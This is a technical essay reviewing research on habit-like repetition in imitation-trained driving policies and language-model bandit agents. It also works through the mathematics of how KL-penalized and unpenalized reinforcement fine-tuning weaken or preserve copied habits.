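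Current models would very probably pass such a simple test. The defender could say that the models had learned a general response of avoiding any action whose outcome is described as worthless in the text. But that response depends on the action's outcome and the outcome's current value, and devaluation and contingency tests are designed to detect that dependence. "Habit" would then describe how the models learned the response but not how it works.

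A model's success on a familiar task doesn't show how it produced its response. Earlier researchers found that Claude planned its rhymes, but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, succeeded at the same rhyming task by improvising.

The similarity version also predicts that when a model gets a new goal wrong, its mistakes will tend to be actions that were common in training. The useless keys fit this prediction, but there are other possible explanations. A model that repeats a pointless action may be predicting what a person with a habit would do, and agents can drift from a goal stated much earlier in the context. A cleaner test would compare two equally easy actions, one common in the training text and one rare, after the prompt makes both outcomes worthless. If the common action persisted more, that would count against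 pure planning, but it would not decide between the habit view and the conditioning view, because conditioning on a result also weights actions by their past frequency.

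## Whether imitation-trained policies repeat actions that do not pay

Ana's clone, trained only on her good days at lake A, would keep going there after the fish died out. Whether that counts as a habit depends on the definition, which differs among the three views.

Those who say copying is habit learning judge by whether the agent learned by repetition, with no reward in the update. Those who say copying stores value judge by what the agent now stores. If the clone's network contains an estimate of how good lake A is, they don't count its trips as a value-free habit, even though it never received a reward. Those who say a language model follows the goals in its context judge by how the agent responds when an outcome loses its value, and they don't count an action as a habit if it then stops.

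| | Learning rule ignores reward | Stores no value | Continues when the outcome becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat pressing from a cached value | No | No | Yes |
| Rat pressing from a value-free habit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clone of Ana's good days | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Language model that stops recommending "save" | Yes, in pretraining | Disputed | No |

Engineers know the learning rule used to train a cloned policy, but they have rarely tested whether the policy repeats unrewarded actions, and the rule alone doesn't predict whether it will.

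### Driving policies that copy themselves

Some of the clearest cases of useless repetition come from self-driving cars. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the inertia problem, in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that sees the last few moments of driving learns to repeat its previous action.

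In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a traffic light to explain the copycat problem. Suppose a driver, recorded at ten actions per second, brakes at a red light for 60 seconds and then accelerates for 60 seconds when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action mispredicts only the first press on the accelerator, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A policy that watches the light but misreads it in 1% of the frames is right only 99% of the time.

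The copycat would therefore do better on recordings that engineers kept out of training, which is the usual check for overfitting, but on the road it would never leave the light. The check doesn't reveal this because the previous action in a recording always comes from the human driver. After the copycat's one mistake, the recording shows the human accelerating, and the copycat correctly predicts more acceleration. On the road, the previous action is the copycat's own, so it keeps braking because its last action was to brake.

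A policy can repeat its last action without being given a list of past actions, because it can often work out the last one by comparing two camera images. Several earlier research groups had found that policies drove best with only the latest image, even though a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. With more images, the policies predicted the held-out recordings better but earned less reward when they ran.

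Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six cases, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than those of the expert it had copied. For a humanoid robot, the average squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. The more predictable clones also tended to get less reward. One walking robot fell over because its knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

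Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, give a more dangerous example. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a human driver brakes, but a copycat policy tends to keep going and brakes late or not at all. To fix this, they trained the part of the network that handles past images to predict the *change* in action, which doesn't require storing the previous action itself. Wen and colleagues had instead penalized their network for keeping information about the previous action beyond what it needed to predict the next one. Both methods improved performance, which is good evidence that the policies had been relying on the previous action.

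The problem persists. Guo and colleagues call the wider family of such errors a standing hazard of imitation learning, because each case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The family includes robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers disagree about the cause. Most blame causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the reason behind it. Others blame the policy's own errors, which lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

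Guo and colleagues prove that more data cannot help in one case. They kept a large robot model fixed and trained a small module to correct it whenever a human operator took over. If the large model outputs a movement of 3 mm to the left and the operator moves 1 mm to the right, the correct adjustment is 4 mm to the right. A module that receives the large model's output as an input can cancel it, and then has to learn the operator's whole action. They left that input out, and success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53% after two hours of human data.

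The copycat problem resembles perseveration more than the overtrained lever press. In the 2019 model of Miller and colleagues, each press strengthens the habit a little. A copycat policy can repeat an action after taking it only once, because training has already taught it to continue whatever it is doing. Human drivers do nearly always continue, so the policy has learned a real regularity. It fails because it relies on that regularity at the few moments when a traffic light or pedestrian should determine its action.

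### The same second of driving with a new destination

Most tests of the copycat problem use the original recordings, where the next few seconds depend heavily on the last few. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) changed the destination and kept the history the same. They took 3,888 real driving scenes, each with one second of history, and used the map to find other places the car could have reached by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This gave about 9,100 combinations of scene and destination.

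The researchers' imitation planner reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the new set. It predicts six possible paths and follows the most likely one. When the researchers had it follow whichever path ended nearest the destination, it succeeded 31% of the time. They also combined the planner with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and arrival and penalized collisions, jerky driving and leaving the road.

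| Planner on the new set | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, path nearest the destination | 31% | 16% | 9% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4% | 33% | 56% | 7% |
| Both combined | 50% | 22% | 27% | 1% |

The fall from 51% to 21% is not good evidence of a strong habit, because the imitation planner was not given the destination. Its inputs were the map and the recent movements of the car and its neighbors. It succeeded in about 1,980 of the original scenes and about 1,870 of the new combinations, roughly as expected of a planner that drove the same way regardless of the destination. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing the lever does not show a habit if it was never made ill.

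The 31% result is more informative because the destination influenced the choice of path in that case. In many scenes, apparently, none of the six predicted paths led where the car now had to go. The combined planner both received the destination directly and learned from reward, so the benchmark can't show which of the two improved it. It also got stuck far less often, partly because it drove into things and off the road more.

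### One button pressed a hundred times

Similar repetition occurs in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) a game with ten colored buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and the prompt lists every earlier press and its reward.

To test for repetition, the researchers wrote the history themselves. They started with two to ten random presses, repeated the last one up to 100 more times, and recorded the probability the model gave to each button. They classed a choice as *greedy* if it was the highest-reward button seen so far, and as *frequent* if it was the most common button in the history. A button that was both counted as greedy, so every frequent choice was made with a better button visible in the prompt.

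The 2B model made the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more certain of it with more repetitions. The 27B model made that choice only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions. It mostly chose greedily, so it explored too little when it played for itself, trying only about 65% of the ten buttons in 50 rounds and then staying with the best it had found.

In a further test, the researchers asked 27B to score each button, adding a bonus for buttons it had rarely tried, and then press the one with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best one it had already tried. So the larger model's remaining failure was a strong preference for known rewards, which a value-free habit would not produce.

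The researchers then trained the 2B model on the game by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table shows the model's choices when the history contained at most ten repetitions. The greedy figures were calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

| Choice | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 70% | 35% |
| Greedy | 22% | 30% |
| Other | 8% | 35% |

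Fine-tuning halved the model's choices of the frequent button, but the model mostly switched to other buttons rather than to the best one seen so far. This is partly desirable, because an untried button may be better still. Choices of the frequent button remained elevated at high repetition counts, so the reward had weakened the model's tendency to repeat but not removed it.

Schmied and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from supervised pretraining and that reinforcement learning is a natural remedy. But in their own experiments, the 27B model also learned from next-token prediction and largely lacked the tendency, so copying doesn't make it inevitable. And when they trained the 2B model to copy the choices of a good exploration algorithm, it lost about as little reward as the algorithm did. All the models had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect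 of pretraining.

The results are still closer to value-free repetition than to cached values, though a slow learner of values could also favor the frequent button. Suppose values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. A button that paid 0.5 once has a cached value of 0.05, while one that paid 0.1 a hundred times has a value of nearly 0.1. The learner would choose the worse button because it has updated that button's value more often. Repetition of a button that always loses money would rule out this explanation, since the button's cached value could only be negative. Some buttons in the game did lose money, but the published percentages combine them with the rest.

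### Newer models that stay with one option

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play a game in which they repeatedly chose between two planets that could give gold. In one version, both planets gave gold 25% of the time. People split their choices about evenly in this kind of game. At the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of runs, and after finding nothing they switched planets only 3 to 9% of the time.

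Part of this rigidity came from the sampling settings. Two of the four configurations kept only the most likely options needed to reach a combined probability of at least 0.5. With two planets, that always leaves only the more likely one, so a planet with a 51% probability is chosen every time. But the models also rarely switched in the configuration that sampled from their full probabilities.

Rigid choices lose no reward when the planets are equally good. They are also consistent with cached values. If the first planet gives a reward once, its value rises above zero. Each later visit without a reward shrinks that value toward zero but never below the untried planet's value of zero, so an agent that always chose the higher value would stay forever.

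In the other version, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random setting, the models chose the better planet at least 95% of the time. However, they nearly always began with planet X, which was the better one, so an initial preference for X helped them. The experiment did not test whether they would have given up that preference if Y had been better.

Wang and colleagues explained the choices with cached values, low learning rates and almost no randomness. Their statistical model had no term for repetition, so they had to attribute every repeated choice to value. They list such a term as future work and say that their extreme parameter estimates might mean the model is wrong. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a bias toward the previous action to the calculated value of each option, so an analysis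 can estimate the effects of value and repetition from the same choices. But the bias applies only to the last action and, unlike habit strength, does not grow with the number of repetitions.

### Copying from the context and habits in the weights

When the 2B model presses green because the prompt contains 100 presses of green, its weights have not changed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, use a new conversation to separate the effects of context, which disappear, from changes that further training made to the weights, which remain.

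By this test, the preference for green comes from the context. If a new conversation shows the model 100 presses of blue, it will prefer blue. Only the general tendency to copy the most common action in view persists across conversations, so it must be in the weights. Pretraining has given the model a rule for repeating recent actions, rather than a habit of performing one particular action, and cloning has done the same for the copycat driving policy.

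Several newer experiments examine repetition that depends on context. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents treat their own earlier responses as examples to follow. In the same state, an agent with a longer history imitates itself more than one with a shorter history. The researchers used this difference to train models toward the less repetitive response, without task rewards, and performance improved across eight environments.

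*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests the cause more directly. Its agents choose which candidates to try next in tasks based on biochemical data, and they tend to stay close to candidates that have already worked. When the researchers removed the list of past candidates from the prompt but let the agent keep learning from them through a statistical tool, it explored uncertain candidates about as much as a standard exploration algorithm would. This helped on some tasks but not others, because staying close to earlier successes is sometimes the right strategy. The agents' repetition was sensitive to success, so it isn't good evidence of a value-free habit.

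Training can also reduce repetition across a conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that uses the model's single-turn behavior as an anchor for its behavior over several turns. The method reduced the influence of earlier turns, but the model could still use helpful history. Training on mathematics also improved results in code.

A habit stored in the weights should appear even when the current conversation contains no earlier examples of it. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) comes closer to testing for one. The experiments give the options meaningful names and vary whether the names match the rewards. Meaningful names make models explore less, which helps when the attractively named option has the higher reward and severely hurts when it doesn't. The effect must come from training, since nothing in the game links a name to a reward. But the result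 fits a stored value as well as a habit, since a model might choose an attractive name because it has learned that such things tend to turn out well or because people often choose them.

The results with useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments are ambiguous in the same way. In mazes with two equally short paths, the model reached the goal in 71% of runs when one path contained a key, compared with 76% in identical mazes without one. The difference is small for about 100 pairs of runs, but the key didn't help. The model may have copied a habit of collecting keys, or learned that keys are usually valuable.

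### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber propose a design much closer to the one psychologists use with rats. They ask when an AI agent can serve as a model of a human psychiatric condition, and their worked example is compulsive behavior, in which someone repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences.

The experiment starts with identical copies of an agent, which earn rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and another trains for a long time. The experimenters then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. Finally, they test without feedback whether each copy still responds. The copies differ only in their training, whereas any two animals also differ in other ways.

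There are two possible explanations for why an agent keeps making pointless responses, and they lead to different predictions. The agent might have a poor record of which response earns which outcome, so it can't tell which responses have become pointless. Or it might have a good record, but an overly strong link from cue to response overrides it.

| | Poor knowledge of outcomes | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
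| Brief compared with long training | Keeps responding after both | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Asked which response earns which outcome | Does badly | Does well |
| Experimenters switch off the link from cue to response | Still responds for the worthless outcome | Stops responding for it |

The last test is the most informative but the hardest to run, because it requires an agent whose habit and goal-directed components can be told apart, and current networks tend to mix these functions. Schulz and Scheuber have not run this test.

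Even if it worked, it would also leave open the main question about copied behavior. They mention the repetition theory of Miller and colleagues but leave it out because it makes the same predictions as excess habit in all three tests. Long training increases both presses and rewards, so an agent that keeps responding may have either a strong habit or a high cached value.

### An agent that has read about habits

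Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text that describes the experiment, which could spoil the result. Textbooks explain that overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, so a model might keep responding after long training because such accounts usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation.

For changes caused by a prompt, they suggest asking other companies' models to predict the result. They tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of trauma, then lower after reading relaxation texts. When asked how a person would score, three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. The questionnaire result therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text.

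This method doesn't work for habits that training has put into the weights, because there is no prompt to show the other models. The proposed alternative is a *told copy*, which is the same model before training, with the training examples or a written account of them in its context. In a devaluation experiment, the trained agent might press a blue button 5,000 times for points, while the told copy only reads that it has done so. Both then learn that the points are worthless.

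If the trained agent and the copy that only read about the training both keep pressing, reading was enough to produce the behavior, and the experiment can't show that repetition had any further effect. If only the trained agent keeps pressing, training did something that the description didn't. This conclusion requires a separate check that the model can use such descriptions, since a small model might not understand them. Schulz and Scheuber also admit that reading a history and training on it may have different effects even in a capable model, so a difference in behavior between the two copies is fairly weak evidence. It also doesn't rule out that training strengthened a character the model had learned from text, such as a compulsive gambler.

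They examined 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or produce comparable states in them. None ran a told copy.

Direct copying from the prompt is an extra difficulty in habit experiments like the button game. If the told copy's context contains the 5,000 presses themselves, a model like Gemma 2 2B may repeat the action just because it is common in the prompt. It would then match the trained agent without using anything it had read about habits. Replacing the presses with a short written summary would reduce this problem, and comparing the two versions would show how much of the told copy's behavior came from direct copying.

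The extrapolation explanation matters most to the claim that machines and animals share a process. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a robot will keep doing a useless task, but the cause still affects where the behavior will appear. A model that extrapolated from textbooks, rather than learning from repetition, might stop as soon as the task no longer resembles a psychology experiment.

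### Separating repetition from past reward

To distinguish a value-free habit from a cached value, an experiment has to vary repetition while holding reward fixed, as Nebe and colleagues did with people. In a version for machines, the experimenters could tell an agent which button to press on each of 1,000 trials, blue on 900 and green on 100, with both buttons giving an average reward of 0.5 per press. They would then let the agent choose freely without feedback.

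The habit strengths would be about 0.9 for blue and 0.1 for green, so a value-free habit would favor blue. With a learning rate of 0.1, both cached values would be close to 0.5, and an agent using them would have no preference. But because the agent has had less practice with green, a learning rate of 0.001 would give cached values of 0.30 for blue and 0.05 for green, and both theories would predict blue.

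Making both buttons lose 0.5 on average solves this problem. The slow learner's values would be −0.30 for blue and −0.05 for green, so it would choose green, while a value-free habit would still favor blue.

| Average payoff of both buttons | Cached value, fast learning | Cached value, slow learning | Value-free habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | No preference | Blue | Blue |
| −0.5 | No preference | Green | Blue |

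These predictions assume that the agent starts with no expectations about either button, which may not hold for language models. *Semantic Bandits* reports that negative rewards trigger much more exploration than equivalent positive ones, perhaps because rewards in the training text are usually positive. A model that chose green in the losing version might therefore be exploring rather than comparing cached values. If it chose blue, it would be repeating a losing action despite this tendency to explore, which would be stronger evidence of a value-free habit. Experimenters would also need to swap the colors between copies to cancel out any preference for a particular word.

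A policy that only clones the 1,000 presses will press blue about 90% of the time, regardless of how much reward each button gives. The test is informative when something else could override the copied frequencies, such as a language model's ability to use rewards in its context or a period of reinforcement fine-tuning.

Two studies partly test the effect of repetition within a prompt. Binz and Schulz showed GPT-3 unequal numbers of results from two options, and Schmied and colleagues varied the number of repetitions much more widely. Neither experiment fully separates the effect of repetition from slow learning about reward. Nobody appears to have tested for habits in the weights. Such a test would involve training copies of one model on the same two actions with different frequencies and equal payoffs, then making the outcome worthless and checking whether the more practiced action lasts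 longer.

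## What reinforcement fine-tuning should do to a copied habit

After a model copies a habit, it usually goes through reinforcement fine-tuning, which may reward something else. How much of the habit should remain depends on how strong it was and whether engineers penalize the model for departing from its reference policy.

Suppose a company trains a model on its old customer-service chats. The human agents opened with an apology in 90% of those chats and went straight to the answer in the other 10%, and the cloned model does the same. The company then fine-tunes the model with a reward of 1 for a direct answer and 0 for an apology.

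### With a penalty

The usual objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty and

KL = sum of π(action) × log(π(action) / π₀(action))

Here π₀ is the reference policy. KL is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. At β = 1, an unchanged model scores 0.10, because it answers directly 10% of the time and has no penalty. A model that answers directly half the time gets a reward of 0.50 but a penalty of 0.51, for a total of −0.01. The best policy answers directly 23% of the time and scores 0.16.

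The best policy has a simple formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the maximum, a small increase in the probability of any action must change the total by the same amount:

reward − β × log(π(action) / π₀(action)) − β = the same constant for every action

Rearranging gives

π(action) = π₀(action) × exp(reward/β) / Z

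where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as the updating of a belief. The copied policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the fine-tuned policy is what one should believe after combining them.

For two actions, the formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

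new log-odds = old log-odds + reward difference/β

The copied log-odds of a direct answer are log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, and the reward adds 1/β. A direct answer is therefore as likely as the alternative when 1/β is 2.2, or β is about 0.46. A habit term and a value term add up, as in Miller and colleagues' model of animal behavior, but here the balance between them does not shift with experience.

| Penalty strength β | Apologies left, if 90% before | Apologies left, if 99.9% before |
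|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 0.455 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 4% |

Reinforcement fine-tuning can have very different effects on two habits that look almost equally strong in behavior. At β = 0.25, the 90% habit nearly disappears, while the 99.9% habit hardly changes.

Routines with many steps are even harder to displace. If an agent must depart from habit ten times in a row to earn the reward, and each departure has probability 0.1, the whole new routine starts with a probability of one in ten billion. The best policy would then follow it half the time only if β were as low as 0.043.

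*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) solves the formula for the β that gives a chosen success rate. For 90% success, β must be 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The same β can therefore erase a habit in one model and leave it largely intact in another.

In practice, penalties are often much weaker than those in most of the table. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. Even at β = 0.04, apologies would have to start out about 72 billion times as likely as direct answers for the two to be equally likely under the best policy. Dymetman notes that some developers argue for dropping the penalty altogether. So if a habit that lost reward survives fine-tuning with a weak penalty, it is probably because training stopped well short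 of the best policy.

Under the formula, replies that earn the same reward keep their relative proportions from the copied policy. Suppose 8% of the copied replies were direct answers in a paragraph and 2% were direct answers in a list, and both now earn 1. Both become more common as apologies become rarer, but their ratio stays 4 to 1 at any β. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the copied policy with the failures removed and everything else in its original proportions.

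All this assumes the reference policy stays fixed. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that some methods use the penalty only to limit how far the policy moves in each round, which doesn't necessarily constrain where it ends up. If the company resets the reference to the latest model after each round, each round at β = 1 lowers the log-odds of an apology by 1. Apologies fall to 77%, then 55%, 31% and 14%, so four rounds have the same effect as one at β = 0.25.

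### Perseveration as a way of saving effort

Psychologists have arrived at a very similar formula by asking a different question. In *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, Gershman (2020) asked why people and animals perseverate, since it seems only to reduce their reward. He proposed that a policy takes up memory, and takes up more if it does different things in different situations. An agent with limited memory should therefore give up some reward for a simpler policy.

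*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* spells out the measure of complexity, which is

average over situations of: sum of π(action | situation) × log(π(action | situation) / P(action))

P(action) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations. The complexity penalty is the KL penalty with these overall frequencies in place of the reference policy. If β is the weight on this penalty, the best policy is proportional to P(action) × exp(value/β), so the agent is biased toward the actions it takes most often. Lai and Gershman (2024) tested this in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* with 200 people who learned which of three keys to press for each picture. Their choices were biased toward the keys they pressed most often overall, and more so under time pressure.

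Despite the resemblance, the KL penalty gives a model a different kind of perseveration from a person's, because the reference policy stays fixed while P(action) changes with the agent's behavior. If the company had only one kind of chat, Gershman's agent would switch to direct answers every time, at any β. A policy that does the same thing everywhere has zero complexity, whatever that thing is, so continuing to apologize wouldn't reduce the agent's complexity. The penalized model still apologizes 77% of the time at β = 1.

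Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of chat. The apology is right in nine and the direct answer in one, and the right opening gets a reward of 1. At β = 1, Gershman's agent apologizes in all ten, because the penalty for telling the tenth kind apart would exceed the reward gained. At β = 0.25, it apologizes in the tenth kind only 16% of the time. The agent perseverates because of what it does in the other kinds of chat, whereas the penalized model perseverates because of what the demonstrators did in this kind.

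That makes the reference policy more like a habit, and Gershman's bias more like perseveration in the narrow sense. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* observes that habits tend to depend more on the situation than perseveration does. Saving memory is also only one possible explanation of perseveration. In simulations in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, perseveration raised the reward rate, but only because the mice's learning from reward was poorly tuned.

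### Without a penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy never apologizes. But the habit can last a long time, because reward training changes a policy very slowly when the policy rarely takes the right action.

The relevant formula is the average update in a policy gradient. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write the push on an action's score as

push = π(action) × (reward for the action − average reward)

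In the customer-service example, the average reward is just the probability of a direct answer, so the push on direct answers is

π(direct) × (1 − π(direct))

The push is proportional to the difference between the two rewards. When that difference is 1, the push is 0.09 for a model that answers directly 10% of the time, but only about 0.001 for one that does so 0.1% of the time. If an engineer instead gives the second model one demonstration of a direct answer to copy, the push is 1 − 0.001, or 0.999, which is a thousand times as large.

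*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces the extra factor of π(direct) to where the data come from. A model learning from reward has to produce a direct answer before it can be rewarded for one, and this model produces one in a thousand attempts. When it does, the update is as large as for a demonstration. The table shows roughly how many average updates it takes to reach 50% direct answers with a learning rate of 0.1, if the two openings have separate scores.

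| Direct answers at the start | Push from reward | Push from a demonstration | Updates with reward | Updates with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 66 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 5,060 | 40 |

Demonstrations overcome the stronger habit almost as quickly as the weaker one, while reward takes more than seventy times as long to overcome the stronger habit as the weaker one. A company that stopped reinforcement fine-tuning after 1,000 updates would find the weaker habit nearly gone and the stronger one almost unchanged.

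Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general version. The average gradient for a prompt shrinks toward zero when the rewards of the model's outputs hardly vary, even if those rewards are all low. They say this is likely when training is meant to reverse an existing behavior. In a simplified model, reward training time grows at least as fast as 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training time grows only as log(1/s). The problem also appeared in small classifiers where they could compute the gradient exactly, so unlucky sampling can't be the whole explanation. A short supervised stage before the reward training helped a great deal, as one would expect if a few demonstrations make the right output common enough to earn reward.

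With more than two options, the copied policy also affects what replaces the habit. Mei and Osband simulated three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and started the policy at probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the worst action was the habit. At the start, the push toward the second-best action was more than four times the push toward the best one, because the policy tried the second-best action more often. The policy was drawn toward a suboptimal action and took over 7,000 iterations to escape. An observer who saw the old habit gone and the reward at 0.9 might therefore miss that the replacement also came from the copied policy.

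### Options that earn the same

Without a penalty, reward can strengthen a copied preference between two options even when it rewards both equally. In the earlier example, the model writes 90% apologies, 8% paragraphs and 2% lists. If both kinds of direct answer earn a reward of 1, the push toward paragraphs is four times the push toward lists, because the model writes four times as many paragraphs. As paragraphs pull ahead, the gap between the pushes widens. If each opening has its own score and updates are small, the ratio of paragraphs to lists rises from 4 to 1 to about 88 to 1 by the time apologies have fallen to 1%.

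This agrees with *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues that the objective itself causes the collapse onto a few of many equally good outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes that collapse. But a theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to conflict with this. For rewards of 0 or 1, *RL's Razor* argues that a policy gradient ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one, even with no penalty. In the example, that would be the filtered model, with the ratio still at 4 to 1.

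The two results describe different procedures. *RL's Razor* treats training as alternately filtering out the failures and refitting the policy to what remains. A complete refit preserves the ratio, but small gradient steps change it, at least with separate scores, because each new batch comes from a policy that already writes more paragraphs. Real fine-tuning takes gradient steps, so I expect it to amplify copied preferences somewhat, though shared weights in a large network could change how much.

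A penalty may not prevent this either. Dymetman points out that a real network often can't represent the filtered model exactly, and a weak penalty then favors policies that concentrate on a few successful outputs. In a toy example, a policy had to write three tokens with the last matching the first, but it chose each token based only on the one before it. Nine sequences were correct, but at β = 0.1 the trained policy produced one of them 97% of the time.

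### Where the old habit goes

A model that stops apologizing after fine-tuning may still have the habit. Three accounts of what fine-tuning does to the habit predict different behavior when conditions change.

Fine-tuning may build a separate controller, something like the value-based one in the animal model, that overrides the copied habit but leaves it intact. If so, the habit should return whenever the controller weakens.

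On the prior account, the fine-tuned policy is the copied policy reweighted by reward, as in the penalized formula. The habit survives in proportion to its original odds, and it remains unchanged wherever reward did not favor one action over another.

Or there may be only one network, which fine-tuning overwrites. The copied habit then remains only in situations that the updates did not reach, either directly or through shared weights.

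| | Reward removed, training continues | Reward reversed | Only the instruction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stores | Apologies return if the controller weakens | Apologies return unusually fast | Apologies return where the controller can't handle the new instruction |
| Prior | Apologies return to 90% if the penalty stays | Apologies rise above 90% | The model does what the copied policy would have done, wherever fine-tuning gave no reward |
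| Overwriting | Direct answers continue | Apologies return only as fast as their current probability allows | Apologies survive where fine-tuning didn't reach, and direct answers may appear where they don't belong |

**Reward removed.** At the best penalized policy, the penalty pushes toward apologies exactly as hard as the reward pushes away from them. If the reward is then removed, so that every reply earns 0, only the penalty's push remains, and continued training returns the model to its reference policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as a restoring drift that gives training a single stable balance point. Without a penalty, every reply earns the average reward, so training doesn't change any score, and an overwritten network would keep answering directly however long training continued.

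The same zero is a problem for the idea of two stores. In the animal model, values fall when the reward stops, and the habit regains control. A controller trained by policy gradient gets no such signal, so something else would have to weaken it, perhaps an unfamiliar prompt, a very long conversation or later training on another task.

**Reward reversed.** Suppose apologies now earn 1 and direct answers 0. With β = 0.25 and the original reference policy, the best policy apologizes 99.8% of the time, more often than the human agents did. The other two accounts differ mainly in how fast they predict apologies will return. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced apologies to 0.1% of replies, and the model opens by asking for an order number just as rarely and has never done so more often. The company makes two copies and rewards apologies in one and order numbers in the other. If fine-tuning overwrote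 the scores, both behaviors start with the same push of about 0.001 and should spread equally fast. If a controller is suppressing an intact habit, apologies should spread faster. This test would be useful but not decisive, because apologies could also spread faster if they share more weights with other things the model still does.

Suppose the company now adds an instruction to reply with only a ticket number, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning never scored such replies. If the copied policy would have obeyed this instruction 70% of the time and apologized otherwise, the prior account predicts the same of the fine-tuned model. If the model keeps giving direct answers instead, it has carried the rewarded behavior into a situation where it was never rewarded, which fits overwriting much better. The kind of mistake is therefore more informative than the number of mistakes, because an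 apology points to the copied habit and a direct answer points to fine-tuning.

These accounts can overlap. The penalized formula describes the policy that training is meant to reach, while the other two describe how a network might change during training. A penalty could keep the overall probabilities close to those the formula gives in the chats used for fine-tuning, even as fine-tuning overwrites the network's behavior in other chats.

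### A second layer of habit

The direct answers may also become a habit. Reward determines the updates during fine-tuning, but the finished model receives no reward when it runs. It computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, just as it did after copying.

Fine-tuning updates depend on reward, so the change they make is not strictly a value-free habit. With a penalty, it looks more like a cached value. At β = 0.25, the best policy raises the log-odds of a direct answer from −2.2 to 1.8. Multiplying that change of 4 by β gives 1, the direct answer's extra reward. If the extra reward had been 0.5, the log-odds would have risen by 2, and the same calculation would give 0.5. The difference between the two policies is a record of past reward, and it stays the same if direct answers later stop being useful.

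Without a penalty, the log-odds keep rising for as long as direct answers receive more reward than apologies, so a reward of 0.5 for 2,000 updates produces the same average change as a reward of 1 for 1,000. The final policy therefore reflects how long the company trained as well as how much reward the answers received. The log-odds resemble a habit strength in that they build up with repetition, but they grow only when the repeated action receives more reward than average.

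This complicates the devaluation test for any fine-tuned model. Suppose customers start to complain that the direct answers are wrong, and the company says so in the prompt, but the model keeps giving them. The model has failed the test, but it did so by persisting in a behavior that reward made common, so evidence about the copied habit would have to come from the apologies instead.

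## How much of the pretrained policy remains after reinforcement fine-tuning

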